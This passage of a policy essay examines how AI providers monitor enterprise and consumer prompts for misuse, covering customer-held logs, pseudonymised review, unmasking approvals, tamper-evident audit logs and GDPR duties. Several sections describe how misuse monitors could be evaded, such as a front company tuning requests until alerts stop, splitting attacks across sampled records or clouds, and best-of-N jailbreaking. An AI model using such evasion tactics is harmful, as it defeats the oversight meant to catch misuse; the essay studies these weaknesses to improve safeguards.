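4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.
5. OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related exchanges. If it finds one, the insurer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.

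The insurer can also enable its own encryption keys. OpenAI then can't decrypt the record with its key alone, which suggests that decryption needs both parties' keys. In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the encrypted records and the customer would control the keys.

Because of the sampling, the insurer will also store some exchanges that no classifier flagged. These could include Petra's question or a colleague's question about a rash.

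OpenAI uses the category and severity to decide whether to act. If it restricts the insurer's access, the insurer can read the records, work out what happened and choose what to show OpenAI in an appeal. OpenAI therefore has to make its first decision without most of the evidence, which the accused insurer holds. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI still keeps and reviews itself.

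### Private Retention and Safety Retention are different arrangements

OpenAI's documentation lists two other options with confusingly similar names. Under both of them, OpenAI stores the text.

| Option | Who stores the text | What they store | Can OpenAI's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Exchanges that a classifier or the sampling policy selects | No, apart from the image exception |
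| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI, encrypted | Flagged content and a sample of requests | Only if the law requires it, apart from the same exception |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI | Content that classifiers flag as a possible breach | Yes |

Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, is the encrypted log mentioned earlier. OpenAI can impose it on a ZDR customer for particular models after giving written notice. It resembles the version OpenAI was developing in August, but OpenAI mentions only encryption, not a customer-held key. The exception for legally required reviews also suggests that OpenAI can decrypt the text when it has to.

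Safety Retention is the power, described earlier, that lets OpenAI staff read a customer's flagged prompts when OpenAI suspects severe risks. A company that signed up for ZDR could therefore be storing its own records for one model while OpenAI's reviewers read its flagged prompts for another, so it needs to check the terms for each model.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, from announcement to public beta

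Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026, after many customers objected to its 30-day retention rule. It designed the scheme with more than 100 of them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial security group helped define what large banks would need, including "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

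The records go to the customer's cloud storage. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after the transfer. The customer sets the access rules, keeps the audit logs and can encrypt the records with its own keys. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company that has turned on only one does not have the full protection.

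Anthropic's scheme probably stores much more text than OpenAI's. The 30-day rule covers every prompt to the Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic's *API and data retention* still lists the rule as a requirement for these models, and lists EFS as a way for eligible organisations to meet it. The insurer would presumably have to store all its exchanges with them, not only those that a classifier or sampling policy selects.

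Anthropic's software then analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or stolen credentials. When it finds such signs, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The insurer's security team collects the case from its storage and can load it into the system it uses for other security alerts.

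Under the scheme Anthropic announced, the customer receives the alerts and its staff follow them up. The announcement does not explain how much Anthropic learns from an alert, or how a customer could contest a decision to cut off its access. Under its ZDR agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules. If it does the same under EFS, it gets roughly the same kind of information as OpenAI.

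*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that the scheme had entered public beta. It works on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. On Bedrock and the version that Google manages, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment.

Eligible customers have had ordinary ZDR in the meantime. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, this lasts on Bedrock until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all their traffic with the Fable 5 and 5.1 models for up to 30 days for automated checks. That page predates the beta and lists customer keys and customer storage only as plans. A bank that relies on Bedrock should confirm before the end of the year that both are working.

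Anthropic refuses batch jobs under the scheme, and using a customer key turns off structured outputs (answers in a fixed data format) for the Mythos and Fable models. The scheme does not cover file storage, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block features it excludes. A developer at the insurer could therefore upload a file of claims and leave a copy with Anthropic until someone deleted it or it expired.

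### What the schemes share with pseudonymisation

Like pseudonymisation under Article 4(5), the two schemes rely on separation. Someone who steals the insurer's encrypted records can't read them without the keys. When customer keys are turned on, OpenAI can't read the records with its own key alone.

But these schemes withhold the whole text from people, rather than only the identities in it. The difference shows in what each party can see of Petra's record.

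| Who looks | What they see | Is the record pseudonymised for them? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's staff | At most an alert or a classifier result | They can't read the record at all |
| The provider's software | The full text | No |
| The insurer's security team, with the key | The full text, including Jonas's name and the bakery | No |
| A thief without the keys | Meaningless characters | Arguably, as with any encrypted record |

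An alert could come closer to pseudonymisation than the record does if it included a stable user number. If an alert read "cyber misuse, high severity, user 52", the provider's staff could count that user's alerts over time without knowing that user 52 was Petra, while the insurer held the staff list. If the alert names only the insurer, the provider can't tell one persistent employee from twenty who each asked one odd question, and it can only respond by restricting the account that all 3,000 employees use.

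CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner, who thinks schemes of this kind may align with the GDPR, depending on the details and on guidance from regulators. That view is reasonable but limited. If an insurer described these records as pseudonymised, the description would be wrong with respect to its own security team.

For Petra, customer custody may be even worse than the provider's log. Anthropic's approved reviewers will probably never meet her, but the insurer's security staff are her colleagues, and her manager may hear about an alert. Anthropic argues that customers' own staff are already trained and cleared to see sensitive material, such as legal advice and drug-safety reports. This is a good argument for letting them see the insurer's confidential files, but it doesn't justify letting them read about an employee's divorce.

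The insurer could fix much of this by pseudonymising the records itself. After decrypting a flagged record, its software could replace Petra's account with U-4471 and Jonas with [P-1] before the security team opened it. Someone outside both the team and Petra's chain of command, such as an external ombudsman, could hold the re-identification key. The pseudonymised text would still have the weaknesses described earlier, and colleagues are unusually good at recognising each other. Even so, most alerts could be dismissed as harmless without anyone learning whose they were.

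### When the customer is the abuser

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses the insurer's stolen credential at three in the morning, the insurer can check within minutes whether anyone was working. Alerts to the customer also work when a company wants to stop an employee who is misbehaving, or when an AI agent goes beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking into an internal database.

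The arrangement fails if the company itself is behind the misuse. Pogorelec cites an operation in Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The operation targeted roughly 50 organisations. If the people behind such an operation had obtained EFS through a front company, the Safety Case would have gone to them. They would have learned that the software had detected the pattern, and could have varied their requests until the alerts stopped.

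Both companies limit this risk by admitting only customers they consider eligible. OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each alert and can act on them. If it suspects severe misuse, it can move the customer to Safety Retention and have people read what the classifiers flag from then on. Safety Retention is therefore more important than its place in the documentation suggests, because it is OpenAI's main way to see evidence that a dishonest customer would withhold.

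Before that step, OpenAI has very little information. Suppose 10,000 companies use such a scheme and 10 of them are fronts for criminals. If the alerts catch 9 of the 10 but wrongly flag 1% of the honest companies, OpenAI has alerts on about 109 companies, of which only about one in twelve is a front. It can't tell the fronts from the honest companies by the alerts' category and severity. If it asks each company for an explanation, the fronts will have one ready.

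Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, also quoted by CBINEWS, makes a similar criticism. He considers the architecture entirely feasible, since security teams have long worked with derived indicators, but thinks verification is the difficult part. One remedy would be for the customer and the provider to agree in advance on an independent examiner. After a severe alert, the customer would have to let the examiner read the relevant records or lose access to the model. The provider's staff still wouldn't see the text.

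### Evidence in storage that the customer controls

A customer that controls the storage can normally delete its contents. The rule against early deletion in OpenAI's guide should prevent accidents, but a dishonest administrator could change the setting, empty the storage or destroy the key. Destroying the key is quickest because it makes every record unreadable at once.

If the provider's index lists a record for 12 October that is no longer in storage, the provider knows that something is missing. If OpenAI also kept a fingerprint of each encrypted record, it could check that nobody had altered a record the insurer produced in an appeal. Write-once storage, which prevents deletion before a set date, would offer stronger protection. None of these measures forces a customer to hand over its key, so a provider also needs a rule for missing or unreadable evidence. It might suspend the customer's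 access to its most capable models only until the examiner has an explanation, because an honest company can also lose data in an outage.

The opposite risk is that customers keep records for too long. The Stack reports that EFS customers will store the data under their own retention policies. If that is right, Anthropic's 30 days are effectively a minimum. OpenAI's records have an expiry date, but Convective's account describes nothing that would stop a customer that can decrypt them from making copies. Petra's employer could still have her question a year later, long after a provider would normally have deleted it.

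Gogia also points out that ZDR moves the work of investigating incidents to the customer. A large bank already employs people for this, but a software firm with twelve employees might have nobody who knows what to do with its first alert.

### Patterns that fall between records or between customers

OpenAI stores less text than Anthropic, which is better for privacy but may make patterns harder to find. The risk is greatest for an attack divided into harmless-looking parts, because no classifier will refer any of them and they will be stored only if they are sampled. With an invented sampling rate of 1%, the chance of storing at least two parts of a ten-part attack is about 0.4%, compared with about 96% for at least two requests from a crude attack of 500. These figures assume that OpenAI's software can compare only stored records. Its index may contain enough about the other exchanges to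 detect more patterns, but as Gogia notes, a system can't detect behaviour over time without keeping some information about it.

Anthropic's rolling window avoids the sampling problem by keeping everything, but the insurer then holds a month of everything its employees have typed.

Attacks spread over several customers are harder to detect under both schemes. If all the accounts in an attack belong to one company, the software can compare their records in one place. If they belong to different companies, it would have to decrypt and compare text from each, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not explain in their announcements whether it does. Many customers would dislike having a program read their prompts alongside a competitor's, even if no person saw either.

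The provider can still link customers through information it holds. Billing details and other account data stay with OpenAI under every option, so it can notice that two companies pay with the same card. It could also compare fingerprints of prompts across customers, which would catch exact copies but not best-of-N jailbreaking, where every version of the prompt differs slightly.

Running EFS on several clouds divides the monitoring further, because Amazon operates the safeguards on Bedrock and Google operates them on the version it manages. If an attacker asks about a company's weaknesses through one cloud and about remote access through the other, each provider may see only part of the pattern. The providers could share alerts, but a category and a severity would rarely be enough to connect the two sets of questions.

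### The provider's software still reads the text

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article in the newsletter The Batch from September 2026, objects that "Our employees can’t see it" is different from "our systems can’t see it". The provider's software has to decrypt the records to scan them, wherever they are stored. The article quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic describing the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you". His description explains who sends the data where, but the customer still has to trust the provider's program.

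As with enclaves, whoever can change the program decides what it reveals. The customer's key gives some protection because the insurer can withdraw it to stop the scanning, though the insurer would presumably lose access to the model too. While the scanning continues, a modified program could send out more than an alert.

Restricting what an alert can contain limits how much it can leak. With 20 categories and 5 levels of severity, for example, an alert can be only one of 100 messages. Leaking Petra's 155-character question this way would take about 190 alerts, which the insurer ought to notice. But this protection works only if the program can't send data any other way, and a customer can't establish that from the provider's description. An outside auditor would have to check what the program can send and who approves its updates.

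When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or its criteria for deciding that something was unsafe. The article called the schemes "a roadmap, not a guarantee". OpenAI has since started its rollout and Anthropic has opened its beta, so "roadmap" is out of date. The criticism about audits and criteria matters more for trust, and releasing the software doesn't address it.

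The article also raises the question of whether someone suing the provider could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers. Neither company had addressed this. In a copyright suit by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that the order did not affect ZDR customers, because it had never had their data. The insurer also faces a more direct risk, because its own opponents in court may demand the up to 30 days of prompts it now has. Under the older form of ZDR, it didn't have to keep any record for the provider.

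### Consumers have no organisation to hold a key

Petra gets neither scheme when she uses the provider's own app at home, because both leave out consumer plans.

She could hold the key herself, on a phone that stores the encrypted records and decrypts them whenever the provider's software requests it. This would protect her well against curious employees, and she would lose her evidence for an appeal only if she lost the phone. But if she were planning to stalk Jonas, the alert would go to her, and she could delete the records and carry on.

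Customer custody works for the insurer because the person who types a prompt is usually not the person who receives the alert. Alerts go to the security team, which wants to keep the company's access to the model and has no reason to protect an employee who is misusing it. Households, freelancers and two-partner firms have nobody in that position, so an outsider, such as a trustee or one of the holders of a split key, has to receive the alerts.

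An app that another company builds on the model falls somewhere in between. If Petra asked her question in a counselling app, the company behind the app would be the customer, so it would hold the records and receive the alerts. She would depend on its staff to judge her fairly. She might not know about the arrangement, and she could not choose who held the key.

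## Review flagged prompts and decide when to restore an identity

When Petra Lang uses the provider's own app, the provider's staff review her flagged prompts, and their procedure determines whether anyone learns her name. Ideally, they can close most cases knowing the user only by a pseudonym, such as U-4471 for Lang, and someone outside their team decides whether to grant the few requests for a name.

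### Eight steps from flag to deletion

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process that a provider could adapt. Software flags an account or conversation, and trained staff assess it in context. They can ban the user, who can appeal. A limited number of serious cases are investigated further, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. The document doesn't mention pseudonyms or an outside approver. A procedure that adds both could run as follows.

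1. A classifier flags an exchange. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each looking for a particular type of harm, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The flag should record the suspected harm, because that determines which labels the reviewer needs, such as "under 18".
2. A reviewer reads the masked record, starting with the flagged exchange. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, open more of the account's prompts or confirm a breach, and writes down the reason each time.
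3. The provider acts on the pseudonymous account, for example by sending U-4471 a warning or suspending it.
4. If that won't prevent the harm, the reviewer asks for the identity. The request names the suspected harm, the person at risk, who will receive the identity and what they will do with it. It also explains why acting on the account isn't enough.
5. Someone outside the review team reads the request and the masked text. This approver can refuse, ask for more context, or release less than the reviewer wanted, such as the name behind [P-1] but not the account holder's. If the provider has split the key, the outside key holders can do this job.
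6. The key system decrypts one account number and sends the identity to the recipient named in the request, such as the employee who deals with the police. The reviewer doesn't see it. The system records the disclosure in a log.
7. The provider tells the user what it did, why, and how to appeal. It can delay this notice if telling her would endanger someone. A different reviewer decides the appeal.
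8. The provider deletes the record once nobody needs it. A dismissed flag shouldn't keep a prompt beyond the normal 30 days, but the evidence for a ban has to last until the time for appealing has run out.

Petra's case would probably end at step 3. The reviewer would see that she had also asked about threatening messages and protection orders. Software could then show her a warning that secretly reading someone's phone may be illegal, along with the number of a domestic violence helpline.

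Companies that review their own alerts under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would need their own version of steps 2 to 5.

Filing an appeal can reveal a masked user's identity, depending on the method. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells users to log in with the banned account and fill out a form, which is compatible with masking. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* invites users to appeal by email or through its support service, and an email reveals the sender's address and often their name to whoever opens it. A provider that wants masked appeals should use a form behind a login and have a separate team handle emails from people who can't log in.

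Anthropic also lets consumers banned for breaking its usage policy export their data or delete their account. An export would help Petra argue her case. But a stalker could delete their account to get rid of the evidence, so the provider has to keep its own copy of whatever it relied on.

### Which measures need a name

| Measure | Does a person have to learn an identity? |
|---|---|
| Warn the user | No, software can send the message |
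| Limit the account to 20 requests a day | No |
| Block a feature or a more capable model | No |
| Suspend or ban the account | No |
| Disable a stolen credential and tell its owner | No, software can do both |
| Alert a parent whose account the user's is linked to | No, software can find the linked account |
| Stop a banned user from opening another account | Usually not, if software can match cards or devices |
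| Report the user to the police | Yes, the police need the user's identity |
| Warn the intended victim | Yes, the victim's, and perhaps the user's as well |

The provider would normally have to leave it to the police to warn Jonas Wirth, because they can first find out more about him and his former wife. The vault holds his name but not his phone number. Telling him that she wants to read his phone would also identify her, which could put her in danger if she is hiding from him.

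It is also hard to keep a determined person banned without knowing their name. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, acknowledged in a letter to a Canadian minister that the company had a system for finding repeat offenders but discovered the killer's second account only after the name became public. This suggests that names sometimes connect accounts when other details don't. A provider could still keep the names from its reviewers by using software that compares them and shows only that U-4471 and U-9020 probably belong to the same person.

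### A worked example with a million accounts

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them abusive. Its classifier flags 90% of the abusive accounts and 0.5% of the innocent ones. Masked review then confirms 95% of the flagged abusive accounts and 2% of the flagged innocent ones. Assume for now that the provider unmasks every account its reviewers confirm.

| Stage | Abusive accounts | Innocent accounts |
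|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | About 5,000 |
| Confirmed in masked review and unmasked | About 86 | About 100 |

More than half of the people unmasked would be innocent, even though the reviewers wrongly confirm only one false flag in fifty. Innocent accounts outnumber abusive ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so small error rates still produce many mistakes. The example also supports masking, because reviewers who saw names from the start would learn the identities of about 5,000 innocent users instead of 100.

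The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Abusive accounts unmasked | Innocent accounts unmasked | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 100 | 54% |
| The classifier catches 99% of abusive accounts | 94 | 100 | 52% |
| The classifier wrongly flags 0.1% | 86 | 20 | 19% |
| Reviewers wrongly confirm 10% of false flags | 86 | 500 | 85% |
| Only 10 accounts are abusive | 9 | 100 | 92% |

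Reducing false flags greatly lowers the share of flagged accounts that are innocent, while catching more abusers hardly changes it. Adding classifiers can therefore do harm. If ten classifiers each wrongly flag a different 0.05% of innocent accounts, together they wrongly flag 0.5%, as in the example.

The reviewers' 2% error rate may well be optimistic. Their accuracy probably depends on how much time they have, and at ten minutes per account, one person would need about 21 weeks to review the roughly 5,090 flagged accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that couldn't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. I also expect reviewers to make some of the same mistakes as the classifier, because a crime novelist's notes can fool both.

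An approver can correct some of the reviewer's mistakes. One who refused 80% of the mistaken requests and 5% of the justified ones would approve requests for about 81 abusive and 20 innocent accounts. An approver who reads only the reviewer's summary would do much worse, because the summary repeats the reviewer's mistake.

Published figures don't let anyone check these assumptions properly. Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025, or about 3%. In the first half of 2026, it reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed. Neither percentage is an error rate for reviewers or classifiers, because many people who were wrongly banned never appeal and some who were rightly banned do. The rise could mean more mistaken bans or more careful appeals. The 2026 reversals come to 0.4% of all 11.4 million bans, which is closer to a minimum for the share of mistaken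 bans than an estimate of it.

TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation was 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. That figure covers social media rather than private prompts, and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* warns that such data may not be comparable across services. "Accuracy" can also mean several things. The classifier in the example labels 99.5% of all accounts correctly, yet only 1.8% of the accounts it flags are abusive. More useful figures would be the share of flags that reviewers confirm and the share of unmaskings that turn out to be mistakes.

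The least realistic assumption is that the provider unmasks every confirmed account. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for its figure. Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million, which would mean roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users in three months. In the example, the provider unmasks 186 people per million. The two rates measure different things, but a gap that large suggests a confirmed breach should be only the start of an unmasking request, and most of the 186 cases would then end with a ban.

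### Threats to life

In an emergency the provider may have to complete steps 4 to 6 within minutes. One on-call approver could decide, or any two key holders if the provider has split the key. The request should identify a credible and imminent danger to someone, and the identity should go only to the police or another emergency service. A second approver reviews the decision the next day. If the disclosure was a mistake, the provider can't undo it but can tell the police and count the error.

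The procedure can't make up for a badly chosen threshold. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge user's posts in 2025. They decided against telling the police because they saw no credible, imminent threat. The company could have identified the user at any time, so it made no difference who held the key. OpenAI has since loosened its reporting criteria, which no longer require a user to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account today.

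A lower threshold will also expose more people who would never have hurt anyone. In March 2026, a Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he noted down places she often visited and planned to wait for her in a sports centre's car park. OpenAI told the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty. His threat would meet almost any threshold, even though his lawyer said he did not own the guns he claimed to have bought. Petra's question names a target and a method but contains no threat of violence.

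Rijo describes a more disputed case, in which OpenAI's report led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before a conditional release. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. Whether or not the lawyer is right, a disclosure should include the model's answers, because "I will do it tonight" reads differently after a reply that helps the user plot a thriller.

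Altman (2025) writes in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that threats to life, plans to harm others and harm on the scale of society, such as a huge cyberattack, may justify human review. These are reasons to read a conversation, but the provider needs a separate reason to identify its author. Suspending the account may be the quickest way to interrupt someone who is preparing a cyberattack. If a user under 18 is thinking about suicide, Altman says that OpenAI will try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it can't reach the parents and harm is imminent. Software can alert a linked parent, but if no parent has linked an account, someone has to find out who the child is.

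The police also send urgent requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. An on-call approver could handle the emergency requests, which came about once a week. The approver has to confirm that each request comes from the police, because a stalker could pose as an officer to get an address.

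### Images that US law requires providers to report

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible once they have actual knowledge of it. An approver must not be able to block such a report. According to PolicyRisk, a first knowing failure to report carries a fine of up to $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users and up to $600,000 for smaller ones.

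The reports go to NCMEC, which passes them to the police. According to OpenAI's child safety report for early 2025, they may contain information about the user and the child as well as the material itself. OpenAI submitted 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. No approver could examine that many properly, and they would far exceed a daily limit on unmasking.

Reports that come from hash matching need no unmasking because software can fill them in while the upload is still connected to the account. New images need more care because a classifier could wrongly flag a photograph that a parent took to show a doctor. Anthropic attributed 2,018 of its reports in the same period to a classifier for material that no database contained. Specially authorised staff should check each flagged image without seeing the account details, which the software can add to the report if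 the staff confirm the classifier's finding.

The law also permits, but doesn't require, reports about certain offences that someone may be planning. Deciding whether to make such a report requires judgement, so these cases should go through the approver, using the emergency route if necessary.

PolicyRisk notes that the law doesn't require companies to monitor or search all user content, so a provider can't cite it as a reason to store everyone's prompts. But a provider must preserve reported material for one year, up from 90 days before the U.S. REPORT Act. It needs a separate, locked store for that material, because the 30-day log and the 60-day pseudonym keys will be deleted long before the year ends.

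### Access logs and what an auditor can check

Anthropic calls its access log "tamper-proof". A provider can make such a log tamper-evident by linking its entries with hashes, so that anyone who checks the log can detect a change. Each entry's hash covers its own contents and the previous entry's hash. In this invented example, the hashes are four characters long.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
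|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | Reviewer R-6 opens a record of U-7310 | 3f9a | b27c |
| 502 | R-6 asks to unmask U-7310, case 88 | b27c | 40e1 |
| 503 | Approver A-2 approves case 88 | 40e1 | 9d55 |
| 504 | Key system decrypts one account number, case 88 | 9d55 | 17c8 |

If someone changes R-6 to R-9 in entry 501, its hash changes from b27c and no longer matches the one recorded in entry 502. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash too. An administrator who controls the whole log can do that in seconds, so the provider should send the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour. Once the auditor has 17c8, it can detect any later change to entries 501 to 504.

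The log should contain staff codes, pseudonyms and case numbers, but no names or prompts. An auditor can use it to check several things:

- whether every decryption follows a request and an approval from two different people
- whether the number of decryptions in the log matches the key hardware's own counter, which would expose an unlogged one
- whether reviewers opened records that no classifier had flagged
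- how long each approver took, and how often each one refused

None of this shows whether the decisions were right. To check that, the auditor has to read the masked text in a random sample of cases and decide them again without knowing the original outcome. If a random sample of 60 approvals contains no improper ones, the true share of improper approvals could still be as high as about 5%. Rereading a sample of dismissed and confirmed flags would also let the provider estimate the error rates, which were invented for the worked example.

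An auditor can't use the log to detect that someone photographed a screen, that a provider secretly recorded identities elsewhere, or that a reviewer recognised Petra from the bakery.

Users could check part of it themselves. Anthropic offers eligible organisations "access transparency audit logs". A consumer version might be a page in Petra's account that lists each time a person opened one of her prompts, with entries delayed during an active investigation.

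### Signs that the procedure is failing

**Routine approval.** An approver who accepts 99% of requests may be careless, or the reviewers may send only strong ones. The provider can find out by having the auditor submit weak requests about invented accounts. If the approver accepts 15 out of 20, the approval step offers little protection. Decisions made in 30 seconds are another warning sign, because nobody can read a month of prompts in that time.

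Kingston and Ferran (2019) reported that the US National Security Agency disclosed the identities of over 16,000 Americans and others with US legal status from its intelligence reports in 2018, nearly twice as many as the year before. The agency also calls this "unmasking". Such a rise doesn't prove abuse, but someone should have to explain it. A provider should publish the number of unmaskings per million accounts, broken down by reason, because the total may rise simply because the service has grown. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo points out that it hasn't committed to including referral counts by country or the number of bans.

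If a reviewer's request to restore an identity mentions the user's town or employer when the masked text doesn't, that is a strong sign that the reviewer has worked out who the user is. Another is that the reviewer keeps opening one account's prompts without reaching a decision. Reviewers should be able to report that they have recognised someone and hand over the case without being penalised. If no reviewer reports this in a year of reading personal conversations, they are probably recognising users without saying so.

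**Requests that serve the provider.** Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that Anthropic voluntarily reported two conversations to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so. In one of them, a user had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Reporting such a threat may be right, but the company shouldn't be the only judge when its own executive is the target. The outside approver should decide such cases and any request about a journalist, a competitor or a former employee.

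A provider that unmasks a hundred people a year and records no mistakes is probably not looking for them, since even a good approver in the worked example agrees to unmask about 20 innocent people. The provider should stop all unmasking, except in emergencies or when the law requires it, until the auditor has reread a sample.

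## Meet the GDPR duties that pseudonymisation does not remove

Even if a provider almost never restores an identity, the log is still personal data for the provider. It must have a legal basis for keeping Petra Lang's prompts, tell her that staff may read them, and answer if she asks for a copy. Key custody makes some of these duties easier to meet but does not remove any of them.

### Who is the controller when a customer's users write the prompts?

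When Petra uses the provider's own app, the provider is the controller and owes her these duties directly. When she uses her employer's office assistant, the contracts suggest that her employer, the insurer, is the controller.

Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since January 2026, OpenAI is the customer's processor and may use "Customer Data" only to deliver its services. The contract does not mention abuse monitoring. Its predecessor, the *Data Processing Addendum* (2024), listed "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the things OpenAI does on the customer's behalf.

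The contract's current wording allows two readings. If monitoring is part of delivering the service, the insurer is the controller for it. If OpenAI monitors for its own purposes, OpenAI is a controller, and the contract doesn't regulate that monitoring because it defines Customer Data as personal data that OpenAI processes on the customer's behalf.

Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) makes the second reading less plausible, because it covers everything submitted through the service and names the customer as controller for all the personal data. However, the addendum also lets Anthropic keep data after the contract ends if this is "necessary to combat harmful use". Article 28 of the GDPR requires a processor to delete or return the data at that point, unless EU or national law requires storage. A former customer does not benefit from continued monitoring, so the clause is hard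 to explain unless Anthropic is pursuing a purpose of its own.

Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purposes and means of some processing counts as the controller for it, whatever the contract calls it. In abuse monitoring, the provider writes the usage rules, chooses the classifiers and sets the 30-day period. The best counterargument is that the insurer accepted those rules when it signed, and that a processor may choose technical details. But a company that can investigate its customer and cut it off is hardly following that customer's instructions. The provider is therefore probably a controller for enforcing its own rules, alone or jointly with the customer, and a processor for generating the answers.

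| Question | If the insurer is the controller | If the provider is the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Who justifies the monitoring? | The insurer, for a system it didn't design | The provider |
| Who informs Petra? | The insurer | The provider, which may have no contact with her |
| Who answers her access request? | The insurer, with the provider's help | The provider |
| Who reports a leak to the authority? | The insurer, once the provider has told it | The provider, normally within 72 hours |
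| Who can demand a flagged record? | The insurer, by instructing the provider | The insurer has no automatic right to it |

The last row matters most to Petra because, if the insurer is the controller of the monitoring log, it can tell the provider to hand over what she wrote about her former husband. The provider's masking then won't protect her from her employer.

The contracts can also leave her without a useful answer. If she asks for her flagged prompts, OpenAI may redirect her to the insurer, and Anthropic forwards such requests to the customer. But the insurer may never have seen the classifier's results. A customer should therefore ask for a clause that names the controller for abuse monitoring and specifies who answers these requests.

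### The legitimate interest test for a 30-day log

Consent is a poor legal basis for misuse review, because anyone planning misuse could refuse or withdraw it. The usual candidate is Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest unless the interests or rights of the people concerned override it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which became final on 10 November, require a controller relying on this basis to meet three conditions: a legitimate interest, necessity and a balance of interests in its favour. The controller should document its assessment before it collects any data.

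The interest must be lawful, clearly articulated, and real and present. "Detecting and stopping the use of our model for fraud, stalking and cyberattacks" would be better than "Keeping our service safe", which is rather vague. The guidelines list fraud prevention and information security as contexts in which a controller may consider this basis.

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that a social network can't in principle treat sharing information with the police to fight crime as its own legitimate interest, because this is unrelated to its commercial activity. A provider should therefore justify the log by the need to prevent misuse of its own service. Each report to the police needs a separate legal basis, such as protecting vital interests if Jonas Wirth's life is in danger.

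Storing prompts is necessary only if the provider can't reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. Critics will point out that some business customers already get zero data retention (ZDR). The provider can reply that it knows those customers better and that stored prompts reveal patterns, but it also has to defend how long it keeps them. For each confirmed case of misuse, it could record the age of the oldest prompt reviewers needed. If only 2% of cases needed anything older than 14 days, keeping every user's prompts for 30 days would be hard to justify.

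Who holds the key affects the result at this step, before any balancing. Reviewers can do nearly all their work without seeing names, so showing names to every reviewer isn't necessary.

The balance depends on the effect on users, what they can reasonably expect, and any additional measures that limit the harm. Prompts are often intimate, and a chat window feels private even to someone who has clicked past a notice. Jonas had no notice. The provider also protects people, including Jonas, from fraud and stalking, which weighs in its favour.

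The EDPB's 2024 consultation version explained that measures the GDPR already requires don't count as "additional" mitigation. Articles 25 and 32 probably already require the company to keep names from its reviewers, so doing that may add little here. An outside key holder who can refuse requests goes further than most controllers have to, and should count for more. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft about training data, also allow technical and organisational safeguards to count in the balancing test.

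The table gives the likely results, though an authority could disagree with any of them.

| Arrangement | Is it necessary? | Does the balance favour the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, and every reviewer sees names | No, for most reviews | The test has already failed |
| 30 days, masked review, key with the provider's own unit | Yes, if the provider can defend the storage | Arguably, if unmasking has strict limits |
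| 30 days, masked review, an outside holder must agree | The same | Probably |
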